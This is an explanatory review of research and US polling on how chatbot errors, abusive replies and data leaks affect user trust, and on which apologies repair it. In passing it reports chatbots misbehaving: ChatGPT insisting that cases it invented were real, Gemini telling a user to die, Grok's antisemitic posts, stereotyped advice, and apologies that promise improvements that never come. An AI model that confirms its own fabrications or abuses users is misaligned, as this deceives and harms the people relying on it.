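Wrong answers may mainly damage belief in a chatbot's ability, while abuse and leaks damage belief in its benevolence or integrity. If so, these failures may need different remedies. This idea comes from research on people, and few experiments have tested it on chatbots.

### Mistakes and dishonesty in people

For *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter mentioned that the accountant had been accused in her last job of understating a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

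Students generally rated the job candidate's integrity higher, and were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility, if she had apologised for the mistake or denied the dishonesty. This pattern did not appear in their ratings of her competence or their general willingness to take a risk on her.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. But people assume that an honest person would never cheat, so they take one fraud as strong evidence of bad character. One honest act is weak evidence of honesty, because dishonest people also behave honestly most of the time.

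The difference can be large. Suppose an employer is 90% sure that an accountant is competent and 90% sure that she is honest.

| | Mistake | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a competent (or honest) accountant does this in a year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an incompetent (or dishonest) one does | 50% | 5% |
| Employer's confidence in her afterwards | 64% | 15% |
| Clean years needed to return to 90% | 3 | 78 |

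The employer starts with odds of 9 to 1 in her favour. A mistake divides these odds by 5 (10/50) and a fraud divides them by 50 (0.1/5). A clean year then multiplies the odds of competence by 1.8 (90/50), but the odds of honesty by only about 1.05 (99.9/95).

An apology confirms that the accountant did what she is accused of. If she is accused of a mistake, the admission does little harm to trust, and her promise to improve helps restore it. If she is accused of fraud, the admission does most of the harm, so a denial that leaves some doubt works better. But denial is risky. In a second experiment, where evidence of guilt or innocence came out later, a guilty applicant kept more trust if she had apologised than if she had denied it. Refusing to confirm or deny an accusation of dishonesty also works badly, according to a review of later research in *Denial and Empathy*.

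Denial is a poor response to a chatbot failure because there is usually a screenshot or a log of it. ChatGPT in effect denied its failure when it assured Steven Schwartz that the cases it had invented were real, and a search of the legal databases disproved this.

Whether the rest applies to chatbots depends on what users think a good chatbot would never do. Most people expect an occasional wrong answer. But someone who believes that a well-made chatbot would never tell a user to die, as Gemini told Vidhay Reddy, would probably react to one such reply as the employer reacts to the fraud. Hundreds of polite replies would do little to restore trust, because a badly made chatbot is also polite most of the time.

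The two kinds of damage are also hard to separate. In a pilot study with 71 other students, Kim and colleagues found that the accusation of ignorance also lowered the accountant's perceived integrity, and the accusation of fraud also lowered her perceived competence. This may have happened because the researchers stopped the film before she could reply to the accusation. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* describes the same kind of spillover, in which a failure of competence harms judgements of integrity.

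### Three chatbot errors compared

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people short conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot got the time of her reservation wrong because it ignored her time zone. In another, it cited an article on mindfulness that does not exist. In the third, Alice said she liked problem solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

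Participants used seven-point scales to rate how angry they would be, whether they would stop using the chatbot and whether they would trust its next answer. The researchers combined the first two ratings into one score, which was 3.69 for the invented article, 3.43 for the wrong time and 3.27 for the stereotype. These differences could be due to chance. But trust in the next answer was higher after the wrong time than after the invented article or the stereotype, and about the same after those two.

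This result does not fit a simple division between ability and integrity. Most researchers would call an invented article a failure of ability, but it reduced trust in the chatbot about as much as the stereotype did. Participants may have seen the invention as a kind of lie, or thought they would not catch the next one. The comparison cannot settle this because it used only one example of each error. A time-zone mix-up is a small mistake, and about 12% of participants' comments on it blamed the user.

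People also disagreed about whether the stereotype was a failure at all. About 40% of the comments called it a minor error and 19% a major one. One participant thought Alice was oversensitive, while another called the reply blatant sexism and would trust the chatbot far less. Breaching a principle can only damage trust among users who hold that principle, so an average rating may not show that trust fell severely in one group and not at all in another.

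*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) found that users who saw more bias in an emotional support chatbot trusted it less and saw less benefit in using it. Doubts about the chatbot's integrity seem to have lowered users' opinion of its ability. The effect could also run the other way, since people who find a chatbot useless may be quicker to call it biased.

*Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search* (Omodara, 2025) compared factual errors, misunderstandings and slow replies from a financial chatbot. All three are failures of ability, so the comparison does not test the hypothesis.

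### How users react to offensive replies

The most direct evidence on offensive replies is old and comes from a small study. *Detecting and Classifying Malevolent Dialogue Responses* (2020) reports a survey of 30 chatbot users about 17 kinds of malevolent reply, from indifference ("I'm not interested at all") to threats of violence. Participants agreed that all 17 would make them end the conversation and stop using the system, that 15 would make them uncomfortable, and that 13 would make the chatbot less credible.

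The difference between the first and last figures is the best support for the hypothesis. The example of an arrogant reply was "I'm smart but you are dumb". Participants neither agreed nor disagreed that such a chatbot lacks credibility, but they strongly agreed that they would not use it again. Apparently, people can want to stop using a chatbot even when they might still believe its answers.

However, the participants only read a list of examples with explanations of what was wrong with each, which made it easy to guess what the researchers expected. They also only predicted their own behaviour, and someone who needs a chatbot for work may tolerate much more than they predict. Still, experiments on merely disagreeable chatbots are consistent with this result, since they found that unfriendliness reduces trust a lot while extra warmth adds little.

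People who go looking for bad replies can end up trusting a chatbot more. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to find problematic, questionable or unfair replies from a chatbot. The participants held 551 conversations and often failed to find the problems they expected. Their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness rose overall, whether or not they had found anything.

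Someone who looks for bias and finds none has some reason to trust the chatbot more, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot is biased, and that a fair chatbot would always pass the user's test. If a few questions would expose a biased chatbot only 10% of the time, the chance of bias after a clean result is

0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

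which is hardly any change. A user who wrongly believes that the same questions would expose it 90% of the time gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%.

Many participants seem to have made this mistake. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, they asked the chatbot trick questions and treated this as their own audit of it. They tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or help with crimes. A user might confirm that a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb but miss a subtle social bias.

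This does not explain why trust also rose among people who did find a problem. The university's article suggests that trust builds so quickly in a helpful conversation that it outweighs a mistake. These participants had also set out to find a bad reply, unlike Reddy, who was doing his homework. The study shows that noticing a flaw need not lower trust, but it is weak evidence of how users react when a chatbot insults them without warning.

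Experiments that expose people to abuse from a current chatbot and record whether they use it again are hard to find. One reason is probably that few ethics review boards would let researchers send volunteers a message like the one Reddy received.

### How users react to leaks

There is even less direct evidence on leaks. It consists mostly of surveys about privacy in general, which cannot show whether, after a leak, people tell a chatbot less or stop using it.

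In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. But many users tell chatbots sensitive things anyway, so stated concern is a poor guide to what they would do after a leak.

Users may not think of leaks when they consider privacy. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024), only four participants mentioned data leaks when asked about the risks of talking to a chatbot. Six mentioned that someone could find out who they were, and another six named a concrete consequence such as blackmail or unwanted advertising. They also differed on who was responsible. Six described the chatbot as if it were a person, and four saw the company as maliciously manipulating their data.

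In the 2020 study of malevolent replies, participants rated "privacy invasion" among the worst kinds. The example was a chatbot asking "What's your password?", so the rating shows that people dislike chatbots asking for private information. It has little bearing on how they react when a company leaks information they have already given it.

The rest is inferred from data breaches at other companies. After a breach, customers tend to feel angry, anxious and violated, and to think less of the company. Some complain to other people or spend less. Chatbot users might react more strongly, because a conversation about an illness or a marriage can reveal far more than a card number.

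Users might also regain trust after a leak faster than they should. The chatbot still gives them good answers every day. Those answers are no evidence about how the company stores conversations, but users may treat them as if they were. People in the cybersecurity experiment made a similar mistake when they trusted a chatbot's security advice because it had correctly told them which button to click.

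### Apologies and explanations

After each of Alice's complaints, Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants to choose between two apologies. A bare apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and a corrected answer. An explanatory one also gave the cause of the error, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble the error might have caused. Each participant compared every pair of apologies for every error.

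| Error | Preferred apology | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory | Clearly ahead of both others |
| Stereotype | Empathic | Clearly ahead of both others |
| Invented article | Explanatory | No reliable difference |

Explanations were the most popular choice overall, and about half of the people who chose one said they liked to know why the error had happened. But when participants rejected an explanation, 12% objected that it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem for the stereotyping error, where the chatbot blamed biases in its training data.

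Kim and colleagues' theory predicts part of this, since an explanation works better for a failure of competence than for a moral one. In their experiment, though, blaming others helped the accountant when she was accused of dishonesty, probably because she might have been innocent. Alice's chatbot had already shown its bias, so blaming the training data could only sound like an excuse.

Evidence on whether a chatbot should take the blame is mixed. The 37 participants in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* thought AI agents more intelligent and likeable when they accepted blame and apologised sincerely than when they blamed others. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* used an investment game with 193 participants. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, a human-like agent restored more trust by blaming itself, while a machine-like agent did better by blaming outside circumstances.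 Modern chatbots are hard to place in either group because they write like people, but about two-thirds of Ashktorab and colleagues' own participants stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions or consciousness.

All of this concerns what people say they prefer or feel. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes an experiment with 261 participants in which Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche also recorded what people did. After a simulated failure, some chatbots apologised or asked the user where the mistake was, while others explained the particular answer or offered alternative options. The two approaches restored stated trust about equally well, but significantly more people went on using the chatbots that gave explanations.

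### Whether people forgive a chatbot as they would a person

An apology normally expresses regret and a commitment to do better, which a human adviser can mean but a chatbot arguably cannot. Participants in a study by Ashktorab and colleagues gave chatbots an average of 2.5 out of 7 for control over and responsibility for their own actions. Many said that a chatbot is just code or that the people behind it are in charge. The same apology should therefore repair less trust when it comes from a chatbot than from a human expert.

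There is also less to forgive, since few people hold a grudge against a program. One participant said they would not be angry at a chatbot over the invented article, because it was only one mistake, but would probably not use it again because it would probably make another. Forgiving a person often goes together with trusting them again, but this participant seems to have forgiven the chatbot without regaining trust in it.

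Kim and colleagues' explanation gives another reason to expect a difference. People discount a competent accountant's mistake because she may have been tired or in a hurry. A chatbot doesn't get tired or rushed, so a user may reasonably see one error as typical of its work.

### Self-correction

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared a chatbot's corrections of its own false claims with corrections from other sources. They recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes to Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. Drew then made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, either Drew, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a web page corrected the claim. The table shows how far belief in the false claim fell and how participants rated Drew at the end, all on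 seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Fall in false belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, but Drew came out of it with about 0.8 points more trust when it corrected itself.

Participants' comments suggest why. Several people in the self-correction group took the correction as a sign of honesty, while some in the other groups felt that Drew had deceived them. One decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". Although the false claim was the same, whether people saw it as an honest mistake or as dishonesty depended partly on who corrected it. This is another reason not to sort chatbot failures into fixed types.

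In Sen and Lee's experiment, participants rated Drew higher after it corrected itself than after someone else corrected it. Sen and Lee also conclude that self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged, but the experiment cannot show this because participants rated Drew only at the end and there was no group in which it made no mistake. The published statistics cover only 102 of the 120 people. Nobody knows what would happen after a second or third error.

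When Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.38). This did not happen in the other two groups. Sen and Lee suggest that designers should build rapport so that corrections work better. But rapport would presumably also make a false correction more convincing.

Users are often safer checking an answer against an outside source. A model that invented a case may also confirm that it exists, but the case will not appear in a database of court decisions. The correction that best protects a chatbot's reputation is therefore not always the safest for the user.

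### Repair that a chatbot deserves

If a chatbot is right about 75% of the time and an error lowers a user's estimate of its accuracy from 90% to that level, an apology that restores the estimate to 90% makes the user feel better but too trusting again. The higher estimate would be justified only if the chatbot improved or the user kept to questions that it gets right 90% of the time.

Much of the trust regained in these experiments was undeserved in this sense. One participant liked Drew's self-correction because it showed that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Conversations with most chatbots do not change the underlying model, so the next user could get the same false claim about spinach. Sen and Lee had also scripted the error and the correction, so the correction was not evidence that Drew could detect a mistake.

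The article the chatbot invented for Alice is a clearer example. In the explanatory apology, the chatbot admits that it writes from patterns in its training data and does not check its answers. It then recommends another article, and Alice replies, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" The second article is real, but she can't tell that from the apology, which if anything gives her reason to doubt the article. A better repair would be to link to the article and suggest that she check any others. She might then trust the chatbot less with citations and as much as before with everything else.

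OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises two experiments in which people relied more on advice when they were more confident in it, whether it came from AI or human experts. In one version of its apology, the AI admitted its limitations and implied that it would improve. If such a promise raises confidence and no improvement follows, users will rely more on a tool that is as likely to fail as before.

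Tailoring the apology to the user could make this worse. Omodara trained a program to predict from people's personalities whether an apology, compensation or an explanation would work best, and it was right 73.4% of the time. Omodara also found that empathy and personalised content reduced the trust lost after minor errors, but neither these nor a tailored apology makes a financial chatbot's figures more accurate.

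Users can tell whether a common error has become rarer, but they see too few replies to judge this for a rare one. If none of a chatbot's n replies is abusive, the true rate of abuse could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 300 replies with no abuse, a user can rule out only rates above about 1%. Showing that fewer than one reply in 10,000 is abusive would take about 30,000 replies with no abuse. A company can run such a test and publish the result, which would be better evidence than an apology that the problem is fixed.

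### What helps after a leak

An apology cannot undo a leak, and the remedies that help depend on what the leaked conversation contained. If it included a password or a card number, the user can replace it, which makes the stolen copy useless. The company can help most by quickly telling users exactly what outsiders could read. If the conversation included something personal, such as a confession about an affair or a description of suicidal thoughts, the company can only limit further exposure, for instance by closing the database, deleting copies and getting pages removed from search results.

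*Is Trust for Sale?* points out that victims who have lost money may dismiss an apology as "cheap talk", and that an offer of compensation may be needed to make it credible. Compensation is a better remedy for lost money than for lost privacy. In the Iruda case, for example, it acknowledged a wrong but did not restore anyone's privacy.

Users may trust a company less after it tells them about a leak. *When Apologizing to Customers Hurts More Than It Helps* (Jenkins, Steffel and Fombelle, 2026) draws on a large field study with a food delivery firm and finds that apologising to customers who had not noticed a problem could reduce their satisfaction, trust and repeat business. A company may reasonably say nothing about a slightly late meal, but people who don't know about a leak cannot change their passwords or watch for blackmail. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep quiet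 when users most need to hear from them, which is a good argument for laws that require notification. If users trust a company less after an honest notice, their trust is probably closer to what the company deserves.

To earn that trust back, a company has to change how it handles data and let outsiders check. Regular tests like Moore's, with planted secrets, would give users some evidence. Keeping less data also helps, whether or not it reassures anyone, because a company that deletes conversations after 30 days cannot leak one from last year.

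## Public confidence and use after failures become news

In most experiments every participant sees the failure. Outside the laboratory, people may read about Grok's antisemitic posts, skim the headline or miss the story. They also hear about new models and job losses in the same weeks. Polls taken before and after such stories give some idea of whether the public reacts. The best polls come from the United States, though few of their questions are about failures.

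### How Americans feel about AI

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys by Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. The surveys ran between March and October 2026, each with a random sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. All five found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depends on the answer choices. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 34% said good and 55% said harm. When Pew let people say they were equally excited and concerned, 37% chose that answer and only 9% were mainly excited.

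Pew's survey is more useful here because Pew has repeated its question. From 22 to 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. The table gives the results for the whole series.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
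| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came between 2022 and 2023. The 2025 survey ended on 15 June, about three weeks before Grok praised Hitler. By the next survey, a year later, Google had listed thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations, Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, Chat & Ask AI had exposed its users' messages, and courts had dealt with hundreds more invented citations. The concerned share rose by two points over that year, which could easily be chance.

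Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor. News of failures may have contributed, but so may worry about jobs, especially among young adults, who have most of their working lives ahead of them. Nearly 80% of people in the same survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

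Another recent poll, by AP-NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 about the pace of AI development. AP-NORC is a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

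None of these questions measures trust in a chatbot. Someone who expects AI to take their job, or to escape human control, must think it fairly capable. The public may therefore grow more afraid of AI and still believe its answers as much as before, or more.

### Whether people believe the answers

A few polls ask about the information itself. The table compares questions from AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) and a YouGov poll (2026). YouGov recruits volunteers online, so its sample is the weakest of the four.

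| Pollster | Question | Dates and sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | How confident are you that what AI tells you, in "chatbots or search results, is reliable and factual"? | 29 July–10 August 2026; 1,036 adults | Extremely or very 9%, somewhat 41%, not very or not at all 49% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How often do you think "you can trust the information generated by AI"? | 19–23 March 2026; 1,397 adults | Most or almost all of the time 21%, only some of the time 49%, hardly ever 27% |
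| NORC | "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" | 7–9 November 2025; 1,090 adults | A lot 5%, some 45%, not much 31%, none 19% |
| YouGov | How much do you trust AI to "provide accurate information"? | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | A great deal 10%, a fair amount 37%, not much 26%, not at all 19% |

Between 5% and half of Americans trust what AI tells them, depending on which answers count as trust. Few trust it strongly, and the largest group in three of the four polls chose a lukewarm answer. Lukewarm trust is reasonable for a tool that is often right and sometimes invents things. A comment published with the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) called the low level of trust "reassuring".

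The best polling series on accuracy, from AP-NORC, shows confidence rising. In the summer of 2024, 64% of 1,019 adults were not very or not at all confident in information from AI. Two years later the figure was 49%, a fall too large to be chance. It was 61% in 2023, but that year's question named ChatGPT and Bing Chat and left out search results. Answers to two other questions moved the same way. The share who thought AI chat programs rarely or never gave results based on facts fell from 51% to 41%, and the share with little or no trust in what chatbots say about the government fell from 81% to 71%.

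Quinnipiac found no change over a shorter period. In April 2025, 22% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, and in March 2026 21% did. Both polls can be right because most of the rise AP-NORC found was in the "somewhat confident" group, which grew from 30% to 41%, and someone who moves from no confidence to a little would still tell Quinnipiac "only some of the time". Confidence may also have risen mainly before April 2025.

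Over the same eleven months, Quinnipiac found that views of AI in general got much worse. The share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. AP-NORC's 2026 survey also found that 52% thought AI would hurt society as a whole, up from 44% in another poll the previous September. But the share who were mainly concerned about AI's effect on how they get information fell from 52% in 2024 to 47%. If invented facts had turned people against AI, trust in its information would probably have fallen first.

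Survey questions about privacy are less directly related to chatbot failures. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, majorities surveyed in February 2026 said that AI would put their personal information at risk. That is a prediction about AI in general, and one measurement cannot show whether leaks have made people more worried.

### A Swiss survey before and after ChatGPT

The jump in American concern in 2023 has a parallel in Switzerland. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, using the same questions. They described seven situations in which an AI might make or help with a decision, and asked how acceptable the AI's role was and how much control people should keep.

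Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. Overall, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide alone rose from 18% to 26%. The gaps widened between men and women, between language regions, and between people with more and less education.

News of chatbot failures could have put people off between the two waves, but so could other events. In that period Bing insulted its users, ChatGPT showed people the titles of each other's conversations, and a New York judge penalised the lawyers in *Mata*. But ChatGPT itself also first appeared then, and its arrival brought arguments about jobs, schools and regulation. The share of Swiss news articles that mention AI roughly tripled, according to Baumann and colleagues, but their count includes product launches and enthusiastic columns as well as failures.

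With only two waves, the survey can't show whether acceptance was already falling before 2022. It also had no comparison group, such as a country where people could read about AI but the failures got little coverage. The questions were about AI, not chatbots specifically. The researchers defined AI for respondents as software that learns from data to make decisions or predictions, and their examples included voice assistants and self-driving cars. A person could trust ChatGPT's answers completely and still object to a computer making an important decision about them.

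Baumann and colleagues rightly say only that the boom was "associated with" lower acceptance. They could have come closer to identifying a cause by asking people in 2023 which failures they had heard about. But people who follow the news closely differ from people who don't, so the study would also have needed to measure respondents' views before the failures.

### What a fair before-and-after comparison needs

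Visits, downloads, deletions and subscriptions would show what people do rather than what they say. They are also easy to misread. Suppose that visits to a chatbot rise by 4% in the month after a scandal. That looks like no damage, but if visits to similar chatbots rose by 10%, the scandal may have cost it growth. The simplest estimate subtracts one change from the other:

effect = growth of the failed chatbot − growth of its rivals = 4% − 10% = −6 percentage points

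This works only if the two were growing at similar rates beforehand, which takes several earlier months of data to check. It also assumes that the scandal did not affect the rivals. If users left the failed chatbot for a competitor, the scandal caused some of the competitor's growth, and the estimate overstates the damage. If the scandal made people wary of all chatbots, the rivals lost use too, and the estimate is too small.

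The effect of Grok's July 2025 failure on its use would be hard to measure even with perfect data. xAI switched off Grok's text replies on X, so a fall in use over those days would not necessarily mean that people chose to leave. xAI also released Grok 4 within days, and new models attract visitors. Some people will also have come to see whether Grok would say something outrageous to them.

The image scandal in early 2026 is worse in this respect, because the feature that caused the harm also attracted users. A rise in downloads might come partly from people who wanted to make such images, so it would be weak evidence of whether anybody else trusted Grok.

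Visits are the wrong measure of how users responded to the news that search engines could find shared ChatGPT conversations. A user alarmed by the news might keep using ChatGPT for recipes but stop telling it about an illness. Visits could also have changed because OpenAI released GPT-5, a major new model, a week after it removed the checkbox that let search engines find shared conversations. A researcher would need to measure how often people disclosed private matters before and after the news, ideally comparing users who had heard it with users who had not. A fall in the number of conversations that search engines could find would not be evidence of caution, because removing the checkbox could itself explain the fall.

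### How much people use AI now

Repeated surveys are a cruder measure, but some happen to have been run both before and after these events. NORC asked separate samples of between 1,090 and 1,245 adults how often they used AI for personal activities.

| | 4–6 April 2025 | 22–24 August 2025 | 7–9 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 19% | 21% |
| Weekly | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Occasionally | 23% | 25% | 26% |
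| Never | 51% | 42% | 38% |

Use grew fastest between the first two surveys, the period that included both Grok's posts and the news about shared ChatGPT conversations. Use at work also grew fastest then, as the share who never used AI there fell from 58% to 49%, before reaching 45% in the third survey. Americans as a whole did not turn away from AI that summer. It is impossible to say whether they would have taken it up even faster without the bad news, because no comparable population missed it.

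These surveys also could not have detected a boycott of one product. If 5% of adults used Grok and a fifth of them quit, that would be 1% of adults, which is less than the usual sampling error. Anyone who switched to another chatbot would still count as an AI user.

Many figures for rising use have another weakness. Quinnipiac found that 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic by March 2026, up from 37% in April 2025. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives 72% for people who have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Both questions ask whether people have ever done it. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once, caught it inventing a fact and deleted it belongs in the 72% for good. A share of this kind can hardly fall, whatever happens. (The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also shows that the share who gave no answer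 to the question about use fell from 11% to 4%, which may account for a little of the rise.)

In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. The remaining 40% includes occasional users and people who gave up, some of whom may have quit after a bad answer. Current use is a more reliable measure, and it has also grown. Pew Research Center found that about half of adults used chatbots by February 2026 and roughly a quarter used them daily, which it describes as a substantial rise since the summer of 2024. AP-NORC found that the share who never got information about the government from a chatbot fell from 69% in 2024 to 51% in 2026.

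Applying the requirements for a fair comparison to the main series leaves little that could support a claim about cause.

| Series | Period | Change | Earlier trend | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues: AI "not acceptable at all" | Early 2022 to summer 2023 | 23% to 30% | None | None |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | June 2025 to June 2026 | 50% to 52% | Flat since 2023 | None |
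| Quinnipiac University Poll: can trust AI's information at least most of the time | April 2025 to March 2026 | 22% to 21% | None | None |
| AP-NORC: not confident in AI's information | Summer 2024 to summer 2026 | 64% to 49% | One earlier survey, with different wording | None |
| NORC: daily personal use | April to August 2025 | 14% to 19% | None | None |

Pew's series comes closest to a usable test, because three earlier surveys show that concern was steady before the failures of July 2025. A large, lasting effect on general concern would probably have shown up by June 2026, but an annual survey would not detect a reaction that faded within a few months. More frequent polling would help, but few polls repeat their questions about AI. Our World in Data (2026) counts two twice-yearly YouGov series, on automation and on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, among the few sources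 for long-run trends.

### Whether distrust spreads

People who lose trust in one chatbot may decide that its maker is careless or that all chatbots are unreliable. In the betting game, distrust spread from one subject to another, but the game involved only one system, whereas a user who catches Grok in a falsehood can easily ask Claude instead.

Polls about "AI" are poor at detecting a loss of trust in one product, but they should pick up distrust that spreads to AI in general. Quinnipiac ran one survey before Grok's posts, the shared conversations and the image scandal, and another after them. If both had about the same margin of error, they rule out a fall of more than about five points in the share of people who mostly trust information from AI. A smaller fall could have gone undetected, as could a larger loss of trust that better models made up for in the meantime.

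The question is also only about information, and an antisemitic post or a leak may damage a different kind of trust. In YouGov's spring poll, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to give accurate information, but only 32% trusted it to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. People also distinguish the tool from its makers. A follow-up in September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. These results are consistent with people judging ability separately from integrity, so Grok's posts could have lost AI companies a good deal of goodwill without changing how many people believe a chatbot's factual answers.

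Lawyers would be better to study than the general public, because news of sanctions reaches them and concerns their own work. The number of American lawyers in Charlotin's database rose steeply after *Mata*, so that penalty did not deter everyone. But this count doesn't measure whether lawyers overall now use chatbots more or less. A lawyer who took the warning seriously might also keep using ChatGPT but start looking up every citation, which would be the best outcome and would leave adoption figures unchanged. A useful survey would therefore cover how lawyers check citations as well as whether they use AI. Researchers could compare places where a court had just suspended a local lawyer with places without a recent suspension.

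### Why people use AI that they say they distrust

Much of the distrust of AI comes from people who have never used it, which partly explains how use can rise while trust is low. Commentators often treat this combination as a contradiction, and a computer scientist quoted in Quinnipiac's March release called it "striking". In NORC's survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. The 38% of adults who had never used it make up about three-fifths of everyone with little or no trust.

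In Quinnipiac's poll, at least half of the adults who had used AI for research trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever. Of all adults polled, 51% had used AI for research, 21% trusted it at least most of the time and 4% gave no opinion. Even if everyone in those last two groups had used it for research, that leaves 26% of adults who had used it but trusted it less.

NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. If each level of use produced the trust that NORC measured, the growth in use between April and November 2025 should have raised the share of adults who trust AI from about 43% to 51%. Quinnipiac found no such rise between April 2025 and March 2026. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the comparison is far from conclusive, but people who already trusted AI may have been the first to use it, and later users may be starting to use it without losing their doubts.

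A comparison between countries also counts against a simple link between AI use and optimism. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Within the United States, however, daily users were more optimistic. In November 2025, 66% of them thought AI would improve society, compared with 19% of people who never used it. Something about wealthy countries, perhaps the number of office jobs at risk, must outweigh any optimism that comes with use.

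Usefulness can explain a good deal of reliance without much trust. Suppose that an answer saves someone 20 minutes when it is right and wastes 10 when it is wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, the person gains on average

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 minutes

and it is worth asking as long as more than a third of the answers are right. This person can truthfully tell a pollster that AI is reliable "only some of the time" and use it every day. The calculation assumes that they notice the wrong answers at a cost of ten minutes. For a lawyer who files an invented case, the cost is more like $3,000.

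The surveys best support selective reliance. In Quinnipiac's poll, far fewer people had asked AI for medical advice (20%) or personal advice (15%) than had used it to look into something they were curious about. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Labow reports, 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Only 4% told AP-NORC that they would check election news with a chatbot first. When Quinnipiac asked about medical scans, 81% wanted both an AI and a human to read them, even if the AI had proved more accurate. Need explains part of this pattern, since people are curious more often than they are ill. But the pattern is also what one would expect if users reserve AI for questions where a mistake would do little harm.

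In the AP-NORC poll, 35% of respondents said it was easy to use AI to get reliable information in their daily lives. Only 20% found it easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate, and 42% found it difficult. So at least 15% of adults think they can easily get reliable information from AI but don't find it easy to check whether it is accurate.

Lack of alternatives matters for some people, such as litigants who cannot afford a lawyer, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, poorer people would probably use AI more often for advice that professionals charge for. Quinnipiac found that 17% of people in households with incomes below $50,000 had used AI for medical advice, compared with 37% in those above $200,000. Poorer people also trust AI less, according to NORC. They may have less access to it or less practice with it, so their lower use does not show that they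 have good alternatives.

Sometimes users have no alternative without AI. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* describes people who feel that companies imposed AI on them, including a woman who had changed her search engine and email provider to avoid it. Hers is a rare documented case of distrust changing behavior. Others will have kept the services they had, and may count as AI users because an AI summary appears above their search results.

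Many existing users, including some who have read about failures, probably keep using AI out of habit. But habit cannot explain why so many people started using it in 2025.

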